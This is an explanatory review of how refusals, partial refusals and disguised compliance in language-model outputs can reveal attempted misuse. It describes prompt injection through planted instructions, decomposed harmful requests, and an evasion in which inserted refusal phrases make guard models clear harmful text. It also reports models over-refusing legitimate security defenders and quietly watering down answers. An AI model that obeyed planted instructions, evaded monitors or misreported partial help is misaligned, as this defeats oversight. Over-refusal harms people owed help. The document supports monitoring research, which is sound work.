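# Detecting Attempted Misuse from a Language Model's Outputs: Refusals and Disguised Forbidden Actions

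## What an output can reveal about attempted misuse

Companies that offer language models to the public set rules on what the models may help with. Attempted misuse is any effort to get a model to do something those rules prohibit, whether or not it works, such as asking outright for malware or planting an instruction in a web page that the model will read later. Such attempts often leave a trace in the model's output. The model may refuse, refuse one part and supply another, or do the forbidden thing in a form that looks harmless. Output scanners look for these traces by reading a model's output and labeling it, and they range from a list of phrases to another large model.

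### The path of a request

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a commercial service, the prompt usually combines the user's message with other text, such as standing instructions from the business that built the application, earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes documents or search results. An input check scans the prompt and may block it. If the prompt passes, the model generates a response, an output check scans the response, and the application delivers it. A log may keep a copy of the prompt and response.

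NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for NeMo Guardrails, a library of such checks, describes almost exactly this arrangement, with the library sitting between the application and the model. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a proxy called Guard, which filters each request and its response independently. Microsoft also runs both prompt and response through a set of classifiers on its Azure cloud. Other providers leave more of the choice to the customer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers can call before or after generation, and Google's Vertex AI has five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm.

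Scanners can check stored logs as well as live responses. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Azure's OpenAI service stores logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, except for customers Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring. Microsoft checks each customer's traffic for patterns such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, and authorised employees may then review flagged content. Scanning the log happens too late to stop an answer before anyone reads it, as a live scanner can, but it allows more time for analysis and comparison across many conversations.

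*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a scanner for responses, gives several reasons to check a model's output even when an input check has passed the prompt. A conversation can escalate slowly, so that no single message looks bad. A disguised request may only become clear once the model starts answering it. A harmless question can also lead to a harmful answer. In the report's example, a user asks about pesticide toxicity, which an input check would have no reason to block, and several paragraphs in, the answer turns into a synthesis route.

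A scanner's position in the system affects what it can detect. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, guardrails may block a response, rewrite it or make the model try again, so the deployed system can behave quite differently from the model inside it. When a response fails one of its filters, PLLuM's Guard can either send the model an internal repair request or return a fixed text instead. A scanner placed after Guard might well classify that text as a refusal even though the model had complied. If the input check stops a prompt, the attempt leaves no model output to scan.

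### Who does the pushing

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, classifies messages by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Tool messages contain a program's output, such as the text of a web page. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking message says otherwise. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models also lists operators (the businesses that build on its platform) and users among those whose instructions the model should give weight to.

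The user is the familiar source of attempts to elicit prohibited behaviour, but an operator can write standing instructions that break the provider's rules. An outsider can also plant text in a document or an email for the model to find. This attack is known as prompt injection, and the user may well be its victim.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compare two of these cases using about 6,200 transcripts of agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In one set, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, while in the other, a tool result contains the harmful instruction. They argue that a monitor should watch the agent's responses in both cases, because the adversary's message does no harm until the agent acts on it. This seems right and is probably the best general argument for monitoring outputs.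 However, an output seldom shows who prompted the action. Even the model may lack that information. OpenAI notes that in applications built on its programming interface, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

A model can misbehave without anyone trying to make it do so. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The user didn't ask for anything prohibited, so there was no attempted misuse to detect. There is also none when a model pursues an aim of its own. AI control researchers study that danger, often with similar monitors, but they treat the agent itself as the source of harm. OpenAI groups a model misled by instructions hidden in a website with the desktop example, as a model pursuing the wrong objective. For detecting misuse, however, hidden instructions belong with harmful requests,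 because someone wrote them to make the model misbehave.

### The attempt and its outcome

Attempted misuse is different from successful misuse. *WildGuard*, a guard model (a model trained to act as a scanner) from the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes them by classifying whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. A harmful request with a refusal and no harmful response is a failed attempt. An observer who has only the output has to guess from the response whether the request was harmful.

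| Output | If the request was prohibited | If the request was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A failed attempt. The observer learns that the model declined, but often not what it declined. | An overcautious model. The wording can be identical. |
| Partial refusal | An attempt that may have partly worked. The observer has to read what the model supplied. | Overcaution again, with some harmless help attached. |
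| Open compliance | A successful attempt, often visible in the text itself. | Ordinary traffic, with nothing to find. |
| Disguised compliance | A successful attempt that looks like ordinary traffic. | Something other than the request led the model astray, perhaps a planted instruction. This looks ordinary too. |

Models also refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that meant the same without such words. The rate also varied by model, from 6.6% for an open-source one to 19.5% for one built with a focus on safety. So a refusal from one model may be weaker evidence of attempted misuse than the same refusal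 from another.

The absence of refusals can reveal even less about attempted misuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone's apps on tasks that amounted to misuse. AutoGLM-Phone, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and two versions of GUI-Owl-1.5 never refused in any of six categories, so someone who watched them only for refusals would have recorded no attempts. The larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of the tasks at the first step. Commercial agents reacted to openly malicious tasks, but rarely to those whose harmful purpose lay behind an ordinary-looking action.

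Partial refusals are visible only if the model is open about them. Anthropic asks Claude to make clear when it is not helping with all or part of a task, though it need not say why, and considers it wrong to deliver a watered-down version without telling the user. If a model did this, the output would look like full compliance. Disguised compliance is even harder to detect because the text or action looks harmless by definition, so a scanner needs the request or the surrounding actions to interpret it.

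### A refusal as a second opinion

When a model refuses a prompt, it has already judged the request, and the deployer has already paid for that judgement. Refusal monitoring only needs a scanner to recognise the refusal. This is much easier than judging the request again, because models refuse questions about explosives and stolen credit cards in much the same words, so a single scanner can cover many subjects.

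Refusal monitoring can also detect violations of rules specific to one application. HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a refusal detector, gives the example of a request to retrieve a credit card number. Whether the request is malicious depends on who is asking and whose card it is. A business can write the rule into the model's instructions, let the model apply it, and collect the refusals. HiddenLayer describes the result as "an early and high-accuracy warning system". Tenable, another security company with such a product, calls it a "high-fidelity signal" and recommends it for finding insiders who are trying to get past the guardrails. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and the 291 refusals given to legitimate defenders are a reason to doubt that the signal is so accurate.

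When someone persuades a model to comply with a harmful request, there is no refusal to detect. Refusal monitoring therefore catches only failed attempts, and its value depends on how often the people who eventually succeed fail first. Tenable compares refusals to smoke before a fire, which assumes that these people often do fail first. This is plausible for a person who keeps rewording a request, but much less so for one who arrives with a method that already works.

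LLM Guard, an open-source library from the company Protect AI, includes an early and simple product of this kind, a scanner called "No Refusal". It is one of the library's 20 scanners for outputs, alongside 15 for prompts, by the count in Cankurt's review, *LLM Guard*. According to its manual page, Protect AI's *No Refusal Scanner*, it can be especially useful for detecting "when someone is trying to force the model to produce a harmful output". The scanner passes the output to a small trained classifier, or in a lighter version to a set of simple rules, and returns a verdict with a risk score. It takes little compute to run. In Protect AI's own test on a very short text, the trained version took 58 milliseconds on average on an ordinary cloud server, and 11 after conversion to a faster format.

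Cankurt describes the same scanner as flagging a model for refusing "without good reason". That would make it a tool for catching overcautious models, which is nearly the opposite purpose. The two descriptions match the two cells in the first row of the table. The scanner can't distinguish between these cells because its classifier only labels whether the output is a refusal, not whether the reason for refusing was good.

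LLM Guard is no longer active. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben on a competing vendor's blog, reports that the last release was in May 2025 and that the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Measuring how well refusals indicate misuse requires a set of requests whose nature is already known. *CT0* (2026) reports a test in which a language model for cybersecurity work received 300 aggressive prompts about cyberattacks and 300 benign ones. The model refused 243 of the aggressive prompts (81%) and 39 of the benign ones (13%), for a total of 282 refusals. Suppose that every aggressive prompt counts as attempted misuse, and that a monitor raises a flag (a report that something looks like misuse) at each refusal. Four standard measures then describe the monitor's performance.

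| Measure | Meaning | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real attempts that the monitor flags | 243 / 300 | 81% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that it flags | 39 / 300 | 13% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 243 / 282 | 86% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 486 / 582 | 0.84 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low unless both are high. The calculation assumes a scanner that recognises refusals perfectly, so the 57 missed attempts are prompts that the model answered, and the 39 false alarms are harmless prompts that it refused. Any mistakes in recognising refusals would add to these errors.

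Precision and F1 also depend on how common misuse is, and it makes up far less than half of ordinary traffic. If the 300 aggressive prompts and the refusal rates stayed the same but there were 29,700 benign prompts, one request in a hundred would be an attempt. Recall would still be 81% and the false positive rate 13%, but the monitor would raise 3,861 false alarms alongside its 243 correct flags. Precision would fall to about 6% and F1 to 0.11. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their results and report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%.

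Two scanners' figures can also be impossible to compare if refused attempts are labeled differently. In 947 of the transcripts in the prompt-injection set, the agent refuses the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. A scanner meant to detect attempts would be right to flag all of these, but Pramod and colleagues class them as benign because the agent did nothing harmful, so they count each flag as a false alarm. Lenin and colleagues also label a response by its content alone, so they class a plain refusal as safe however bad the request was.

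## Recognising explicit refusals, and what a refusal proves

To use a refusal as evidence of misuse, a program has to recognise that the model declined, and someone then has to infer that the request broke the rules. Programs can recognise plain refusals quite reliably, although a method that works on one model may fail badly on another. Inferring misuse from a refusal is much less reliable, because models decline for many reasons and sometimes refuse people whose requests are legitimate.

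### Phrase lists

The simplest detector searches a response for stock wording such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of a cyber defence competition, counted refusals this way. Its list of phrases contains statements of inability ("I'm unable to"), apologies that lead into a refusal, references to policy ("against my guidelines") and warnings about misuse ("potentially malicious" or "could be used for"). A response counts as a refusal if any of these phrases appears anywhere in it, whatever the context. If a user asks for an email turning down an invitation, the draft may well contain "I'm unable to attend", and the detector will record a refusal.

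Refusals also differ between models. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) collected the most frequent replies from each model they tested and checked by hand which were refusals, making a separate list for each model. Llama 3.1 70B tended to write "I can't help with that", and Gemini 1.5 Pro "I cannot fulfill your request". One of GPT-4o's stock replies began "I'm here to promote positive and respectful interactions" and invited the user to ask for something else, without stating that the model was declining. A list written without looking at GPT-4o's replies would probably miss it.

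These tailored lists labeled about 72% of all responses as refusals. In a sample that people checked, about 86% were refusals. If nearly all the responses labeled as refusals were in fact refusals, the lists caught roughly five refusals in six.

### A small trained classifier

A trained classifier learns to recognise refusals from labeled examples, so nobody has to list the phrases they contain. The classifier in LLM Guard's "No Refusal" scanner is a version of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model with 82 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Protect AI's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1*, the company trained it on refusals from several language models and ordinary responses, with about one refusal for every nine ordinary responses. The classifier scores each response, and the scanner flags those that score above a threshold, which is 0.5 in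 the manual's example. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed refusals.

In Protect AI's own evaluation, the classifier found 98% of refusals, and 93% of the responses it flagged were refusals. Together with its overall accuracy of 98.9%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1% of the responses that weren't refusals. The company warns that performance may drop on styles and topics missing from the training data. The classifier is for English only, and because it dates from 2024, its training data can't include refusals by current models. The example code cuts off each text after 512 tokens, so the classifier would miss a refusal at the end of a long answer.

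Speed is the main advantage, though the published evidence for it is limited. The average of 58 milliseconds given earlier comes from only five runs, the slowest of which took over 150 milliseconds. Protect AI measured an average of about 7 milliseconds using the faster format on a server with a graphics processor.

### Guard models and judges

WildGuard takes both the request and the response as input when it classifies whether the response is a refusal. Including the request should help with cases like the email, where the user asked for the words of refusal. This approach requires a larger model and more computation for every response.

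A general-purpose language model can also recognise refusals if it is given instructions. Khorramrouz and Levy used this method, often called "LLM as a judge", to classify the responses that their phrase lists had left unclassified. In the prompt, they defined compliance, partial refusal and refusal, gave examples, and told the judge to pay attention to the last sentences. They also asked for an explanation before the label, which improved the results. One weakness is that each model judged its own responses, and a model that writes evasive answers may also misread them.

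Two graduate students from outside the team then labeled 500 responses. The combination of phrase lists and judge matched their labels about 92% of the time, which is only modestly better than the 86% or so that a program would score by answering "refusal" every time. The F1 scores for each label are more informative. They were 98% for refusals but only about 54% for partial refusals, which are much harder to identify.

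### Comparing detectors with human labels

Three other studies tested detectors against people, and phrase lists did very differently in each.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They labeled its responses to 50 harmful instructions by hand, then compared how well a phrase list and a guard model from the Llama family detected the refusals. Their percentages imply that 25 of the responses were refusals. The phrase list found 9 of them with no false alarms, and the guard model found 21 with 3 false alarms.

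The guard model was clearly better at finding refusals, but with so few refusals, the exact rates are uncertain. The phrase list's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%, and the guard model's from 65% to 94%. Llama guard models normally label text as safe or unsafe and have no label for refusals. If Yang and colleagues used theirs this way, it worked because every instruction was harmful, so a safe response was usually a refusal. That approach would not work in ordinary traffic, where most safe responses are helpful answers.

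For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, three of the researchers labeled 200 responses and settled disagreements by majority vote. The phrase list agreed with the majority 80% of the time, but it flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, while the majority labeled 35% as refusals. Those figures imply that the list caught 65 of the 70 refusals and wrongly flagged 35 of the other 130 responses.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Three of the researchers labeled a model's responses, and the main comparison covers the 401 on which all three agreed.

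| Detector | Test | Share of refusals it found | Share of other responses it wrongly flagged | Overall agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Yang and colleagues, 50 responses | 36% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama guard model | Yang and colleagues, 50 responses | 84% | 12% | 86% |
| Phrase list | *Defensive Refusal Bias*, 200 responses | 93% | 27% | 80% |
| Phrase list | Joad and colleagues, 401 responses | Not given | Not given | 90.0% |
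| WildGuard | Joad and colleagues, 401 responses | Not given | Not given | 96.3% |

The phrase lists in the first two studies erred in opposite directions, probably in large part because they contained different kinds of phrases. The examples that Yang and colleagues give from their list are direct refusals such as "I cannot help with that". A narrow list like this rarely counts other answers as refusals, but it misses a model that declines in its own words, and Yang and colleagues found such lists less reliable for reasoning models. The competition study's list also included warnings about misuse, which are common in helpful answers about security. A defender who asks what a suspicious file does may get a complete analysis that calls the file "potentially malicious", and the list would count that as a refusal. Phrase lists therefore have no typical error rate, and anyone who uses one has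 to check it on the model and the kind of traffic it will be used for.

WildGuard's 96.3% agreement excludes the responses that people found difficult. When Joad and colleagues included these and used the majority label, agreement fell to 89.5%. On the disputed responses alone, WildGuard matched the majority less than half the time.

WildGuard labeled two disputed responses as refusals. One answered a question about where to take a friend for dinner by asking what food the friend liked. In the other, the model wrote that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information about bed bugs. The labels are defensible readings of the text, but a misuse monitor that relied on them would flag a harmless question about dinner. Better classifiers won't remove the problem entirely, because the three annotators agreed with one another on only 90% to 95% of responses.

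### Refusal markers from the provider

Some providers now mark refusals themselves, so a monitor may not have to interpret text to find them. OpenAI added its marker with Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model's response fit a format the developer has specified. A model that refuses can't sensibly follow that format, so the programming interface (API) returns a separate "refusal" value that software can detect, as OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains. In an older version of OpenAI's Java library, the refusal has its own part of the message, which contains the model's explanation, according to the reference page *Class ChatCompletionContentPartRefusal*. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* notes that a response can also break the format because it reached its length limit, so a monitor shouldn't treat every malformed response as a refusal.

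The marker may not cover every refusal. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, users reported that the field stayed empty even when the model had refused. One complained that the announcement had led them to expect the marker for all calls. The thread concerns a GPT-4o model and may be out of date, but it is a good reason to test the field before relying on it.

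Anthropic's marker has a different origin. Every successful response from Claude includes a field called "stop_reason", and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes the value "refusal" to safety classifiers, which are separate from the model's own decision to decline. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a second field, "stop_details", which can name one of five categories:

| Category | What the request could do |
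|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware development |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| frontier_llm | Help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in the response |
| general_harms | Break the usage policy in some other area |

The category can also be empty. The field includes a written explanation, but Anthropic advises developers not to build software that relies on its wording, which may change.

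A monitor that reads only this marker will miss many refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that when Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A phrase list will miss refusals where the classifiers step in before Claude has written anything, because the response is empty. A complete count therefore needs both the marker and a text detector.

Some marked refusals are easy to overlook too. The API reports them as successful responses, so a developer who watches only for errors won't see them. A developer can also have the API retry a refused request on another Claude model. If that model answers, the main "stop_reason" no longer shows a refusal, and a "fallback" block in the response's content records the refusal and its category instead. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model, so someone who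 keeps trying for ten turns could leave only one refusal in the log.

Anthropic's billing rules give a hint about how reliable its refusal categories are. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it does so only for the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it measures few false positives. Cyber refusals are free, presumably because more of them are mistakes. Anthropic doesn't publish its false-positive rates.

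Even a correct marker may be weak evidence of intent. A reasoning refusal usually comes from a prompt that asks Claude to fill in a scratchpad or a "reasoning" field before it answers. A developer might include that request to get better answers or to debug an application. The request may also be in the application's standing instructions or a tool description, in which case the person chatting with Claude did not write it.

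### Declining and being unable

Models often decline requests that aren't prohibited. Joad and colleagues separate refusals on grounds of safety or policy from cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague to answer. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and no model can give tomorrow's exact share price, but asking for either isn't attempted misuse. Only refusals on grounds of safety or policy are direct evidence of attempted misuse, and some of those refusals are mistakes.

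Most of the detectors described so far don't make this distinction. "I'm unable to" can introduce a policy refusal or an admission of ignorance, and both LLM Guard's classifier and WildGuard put every refusal under one label. The ambiguity is a particular problem in business applications. If a model writes that it can't retrieve a customer's card number, the rules may forbid it, or the model may have no access to the database. A monitor could pass each refusal to a judge that classifies the reason, which seems worth the extra step wherever statements of inability are common.

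The stated reason for a refusal is still an imperfect guide to the user's intent. Joad and colleagues describe a user who asks how to erase evidence from a crime scene and receives a safety refusal. When the user asks how to "get rid of the stuff at the place before they come", the model asks for clarification. The user could have the same purpose in both cases. A monitor that kept only policy refusals would therefore discard some real attempts at misuse along with the requests for transcripts and share prices.

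### Refused defenders

A policy refusal can also be a mistake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* tests this unusually cleanly, because its requests came from the competition's student teams, who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers. Any refusal would therefore be a false alarm if treated as a sign of misuse. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

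The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but the rate varied widely by task. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a computer harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and none for reading logs. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. Refusals therefore seem to reveal more about a request's subject than about its purpose.

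Defenders' prompts were refused more often when they mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for the rest). The researchers suggest that models associate such claims with attackers who pretend to be security researchers. In one case, a user asked Llama for a tool to try default passwords across a network, as training for a competition. Llama refused, but gave a full answer when the researchers replaced the competition with a "challenge".

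Removing the mention of authorisation from refused prompts lowered the refusal rate on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the researchers describe rewriting only prompts that had already been refused, so some of the drop may come from asking again. They also report a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a mention of authorisation, but this figure appears to be based on only about ten prompts.

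The phrase list is a more serious problem for this study. It includes warnings about misuse, which are likely to appear in good answers about malware, so it may have exaggerated the refusal rate for the tasks that look worst. The total also includes deflections and vague advice, some of which may be partial refusals. Correcting for this is hard because the list flagged half of the validation sample but only 12.2% of the competition conversations, so the two must contain different mixes of responses. If 35% of the 291 recorded refusals were misclassified, as in the sample, about 190 would remain, or 8% of all requests. That would still be a lot of refusals for people who had done nothing wrong, and it is broadly in line with the separate test described earlier, in which a cybersecurity model refused 13% of benign prompts.

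Newer models may behave better, but the problem persists. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that benign security work can trigger its cyber category, and it invites people with a legitimate defensive purpose to apply to a Cyber Verification Program. A provider that knows an account belongs to a verified defender can take that into account when interpreting a cyber refusal, but an outside monitor that sees only the output can't.

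### Refusals that depend on the target

In the competition, models refused requests that weren't misuse. Khorramrouz and Levy examined the opposite error, misuse that a model doesn't refuse. They sent models only malicious requests, so a refusal monitor would miss every attempt that a model answered without refusing. They wrote 800 templates for hateful or demeaning content and made 41 versions of each, changing only the demographic group named, which produced 32,800 prompts.

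The models refused prompts targeting some groups more often than others. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always among the three groups with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the lowest. Among religions, the models refused requests aimed at Jews and Muslims most often and those aimed at Taoists least often. Gemini and Llama complied least often when the target was transgender men or women. Only GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders, although it did treat nationalities, religions and sexual orientations differently.

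The pattern largely held when the researchers combined two groups in one prompt. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion that models seldom protected often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for that nationality or religion alone. Llama complied about twice as often as the other models, so the same malicious requests would leave fewer refusals in its logs.

These models are also from 2024, and the ranking of groups may have changed since, but the consequence for monitoring doesn't depend on the exact ranking. If users attacked Jews and Taoists equally often, a monitor that counted refusals would still report more attacks on Jews. A provider that used those counts to judge which groups its users were hostile to would partly be measuring which groups its own model refuses to attack more often.

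## Partial refusals and refusals mixed with forbidden content

Many answers decline and help at once, and these are much harder to label than plain refusals, as Khorramrouz and Levy found. This is partly because researchers define partial refusal differently, so the same answer can count as a refusal in one study and as compliance in another.

### Rival labeling schemes

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorts models' answers to its look-alike prompts, described earlier, into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however poor. Full refusal is a statement that the model won't answer, or an answer that only suggests an alternative. Partial refusal is any mixture of the two, even an answer that refuses and then does everything the user asked. In one example, a model warned that killing time at an airport is unsafe, then listed ways to pass the time there.

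Partial refusals can be common. An early version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. If a monitor treated refusals as signs of misuse, its false positive rate on these prompts would be 38% if it counted only full refusals and about 60% if it also counted partial ones.

*OR-Bench* (2024), another test of overcautious models, separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, in which the model offers an alternative and may not mention the original question. It has no label for a response that mixes refusal and compliance. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, has labels for both partial compliance and indirect refusal, but it excludes both from its headline refusal rate and reports them separately as "soft refusal".

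*WildGuard* had annotators label each response as a refusal or not. Under its rules, a response counts as a refusal if the model declines outright, steers the user towards something else, or helps with one part of the request and declines another. It doesn't count if the model refuses and then answers anyway, attaches a warning to a full answer, or hides the answer in a story. A failed attempt to help counts as compliance, such as explaining how to make a bath bomb when the user asked how to make a bomb.

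Other schemes consider either the content a response provides or whether it states a refusal, but not both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, use only the content. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the assistant says anywhere in it that it can't or won't do what the user asked. This includes responses that go on to provide the requested content, but not those that change the subject without such a statement.

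Even the same term can mean different things. Khorramrouz and Levy use "partial refusal" for an answer that complies but adds a disclaimer, ethical remarks or elements of refusal. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses the term in much the same way, for answers such as "I do not endorse but I suppose you could". *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts such an answer as plain compliance because the user got the content.

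### Four answers to a quiz question

A harmless example shows how far apart the schemes are. Suppose a school's tutoring application forbids the model to give quiz answers, and a pupil asks for the capital of Australia and the longest river in Africa. The model might reply in any of these ways:

- **Refuse, then answer:** "I can't give quiz answers. They are Canberra and the Nile."
- **Warn, then answer:** "You'd learn more by looking these up, but they are Canberra and the Nile."
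- **Answer half:** "The capital is Canberra. I can't help with the river."
- **Redirect:** "A good atlas shows the capitals and rivers of every continent."

The labels below are what each scheme's written rules seem to require. A judge applying those rules might well label some cases differently.

| Scheme | Refuse, then answer | Warn, then answer | Answer half | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Partial refusal | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal |
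| *OR-Bench* | Unclear | Direct answer | Unclear | Indirect refusal |
| *WildGuard* | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Partial refusal | Partial refusal | Partial refusal | Refusal |
| *Which Words a Model Fears* | Refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not a refusal |
| *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance | Refusal |
| Li and colleagues | Full compliance | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Non-compliance |

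The schemes disagree about every answer. They come closest to agreeing on the redirect, but an automatic judge can easily misclassify it. In a test with 100 unsafe prompts, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports surprisingly low refusal rates for Anthropic's models. The models pointed users towards support services without formally refusing, and the judge recorded this as engaging with the request.

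The best labels depend on the monitor's purpose. If it is meant to find attempts, it should flag every answer in which the model held something back or said that it would, which includes all of these answers except the one with a warning. If it is meant to find only attempts that succeeded, it should flag every answer that names Canberra and ignore the redirect. The warning by itself is weak evidence, since models also attach warnings to ordinary answers about medicine or wiring.

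A scanner also can't rely on how an answer opens. The labeling guide for *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has separate labels for the opening and the place where the model declines. Its example "I can help with creative writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" opens as compliance but is a refusal overall.

Most of these schemes would fail on the quietly watered-down responses mentioned earlier, which appear cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) includes a label for them. To recognise one, a scanner would need some information about what a full answer would contain.

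### Separate labels for declining and harm

Knowing whether a model refused doesn't tell you whether its text is harmful, or vice versa. *WildGuard* gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model might explain how, or it might refuse to discuss violence. Both responses are harmless, so a harm label doesn't distinguish them.

WildGuard tested the shortcut discussed earlier by counting every response that Llama Guard 2 labeled safe as a refusal. This method reached an F1 score of 85% on responses to harmful prompts, but only 64% when responses to harmless prompts were added. GPT-4, when asked directly about refusals, scored 98% on the full set.

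A refusal label can't replace a harm label, because a model may decline one part of a request and give dangerous help with another. This is probably the most important kind of refusal for a misuse monitor to find, since the attempt partly worked but anyone counting refusals would record it as a failure.

The harm label is harder to get right. Three people labeled each of the 1,725 exchanges in WildGuard's test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

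### Refusal phrases that mislead guard models

A guard model that labels both refusal and harmfulness can still confuse the two. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, suspected that guard models learn to treat refusal wording as proof that a text is harmless. They first audited WildGuard's training data, which contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 responses labeled as refusals were also labeled "unharmful". In the data used to train GuardReasoner, another guard model, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) were labeled harmful.

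This imbalance probably exists because developers of such datasets often collect harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without safety training.

The zero in WildGuard's data is also partly due to how refusals are defined. An answer that refuses and then complies counts as compliance, so some of the other 10,635 responses may well contain refusal wording. The developers also used GPT-4 to label training data, and their published prompt has harm rated only for responses that aren't refusals. If they used that prompt for the training data, GPT-4 could not have labeled a response as both a refusal and harmful. The audit therefore can't establish how often refusal wording appears in harmful text.

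The experiment that followed is better evidence. Feng and colleagues took responses already labeled harmful, 282 from WildGuard's test set and 394 from the Aegis2 dataset. They inserted a short refusal phrase at the beginning, middle or end and left the rest unchanged. The text was as harmful as before, so a sound guard model should still have flagged it. They tested three refusal phrases on nine guard models from six families. As a control, they inserted three sentences that didn't refuse anything.

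They summarised the results as a detection failure rate:

detection failure rate = harmful responses that the guard model first flags, but clears after at least one of the three insertions ÷ all harmful responses

Responses that the guard model missed from the start don't count as failures, so the rate can never exceed its recall.

With the refusal phrase at the beginning, WildGuard-7B had a failure rate of 37.7% on its own test set, compared with 0.7% for the control sentences. Its recall on the unaltered responses was 67.4%, so refusal phrases overturned more than half of its correct detections. On the Aegis2 responses, its failure rate was between 55% and 59%, depending on the phrase's position.

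The smaller version of GuardReasoner failed on 21.7% of the responses in WildGuard's test set and the larger on 16.0%, compared with 5% to 6% for the control sentences. Two guard models trained on data derived from Aegis2 failed on only 5.6% and 4.9% of the responses, hardly above the rates for the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe responses that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject, so guard models trained on it learn from many kinds of harmless answer besides the stock refusal.

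This pattern supports the idea that the training data causes the weakness. But the guard models differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would train separate copies of the same model on each kind of data. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data, also had the weakness.

When a phrase changed WildGuard's harm label from harmful to harmless, it also changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal 62% of the time. A misuse monitor that treats refusals as evidence of an attempt would still flag those exchanges, but it would record successful misuse as a failed attempt. Most of the remaining cases would presumably look like ordinary help.

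Feng and colleagues also found a repair that doesn't require retraining. For each guard model, they collected 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had overturned a correct verdict, along with ordinary refusals and ordinary compliant answers. They then used an optimisation procedure to find a small set of internal components that caused the mistake but that the guard model didn't need for ordinary text. They permanently switched off those components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

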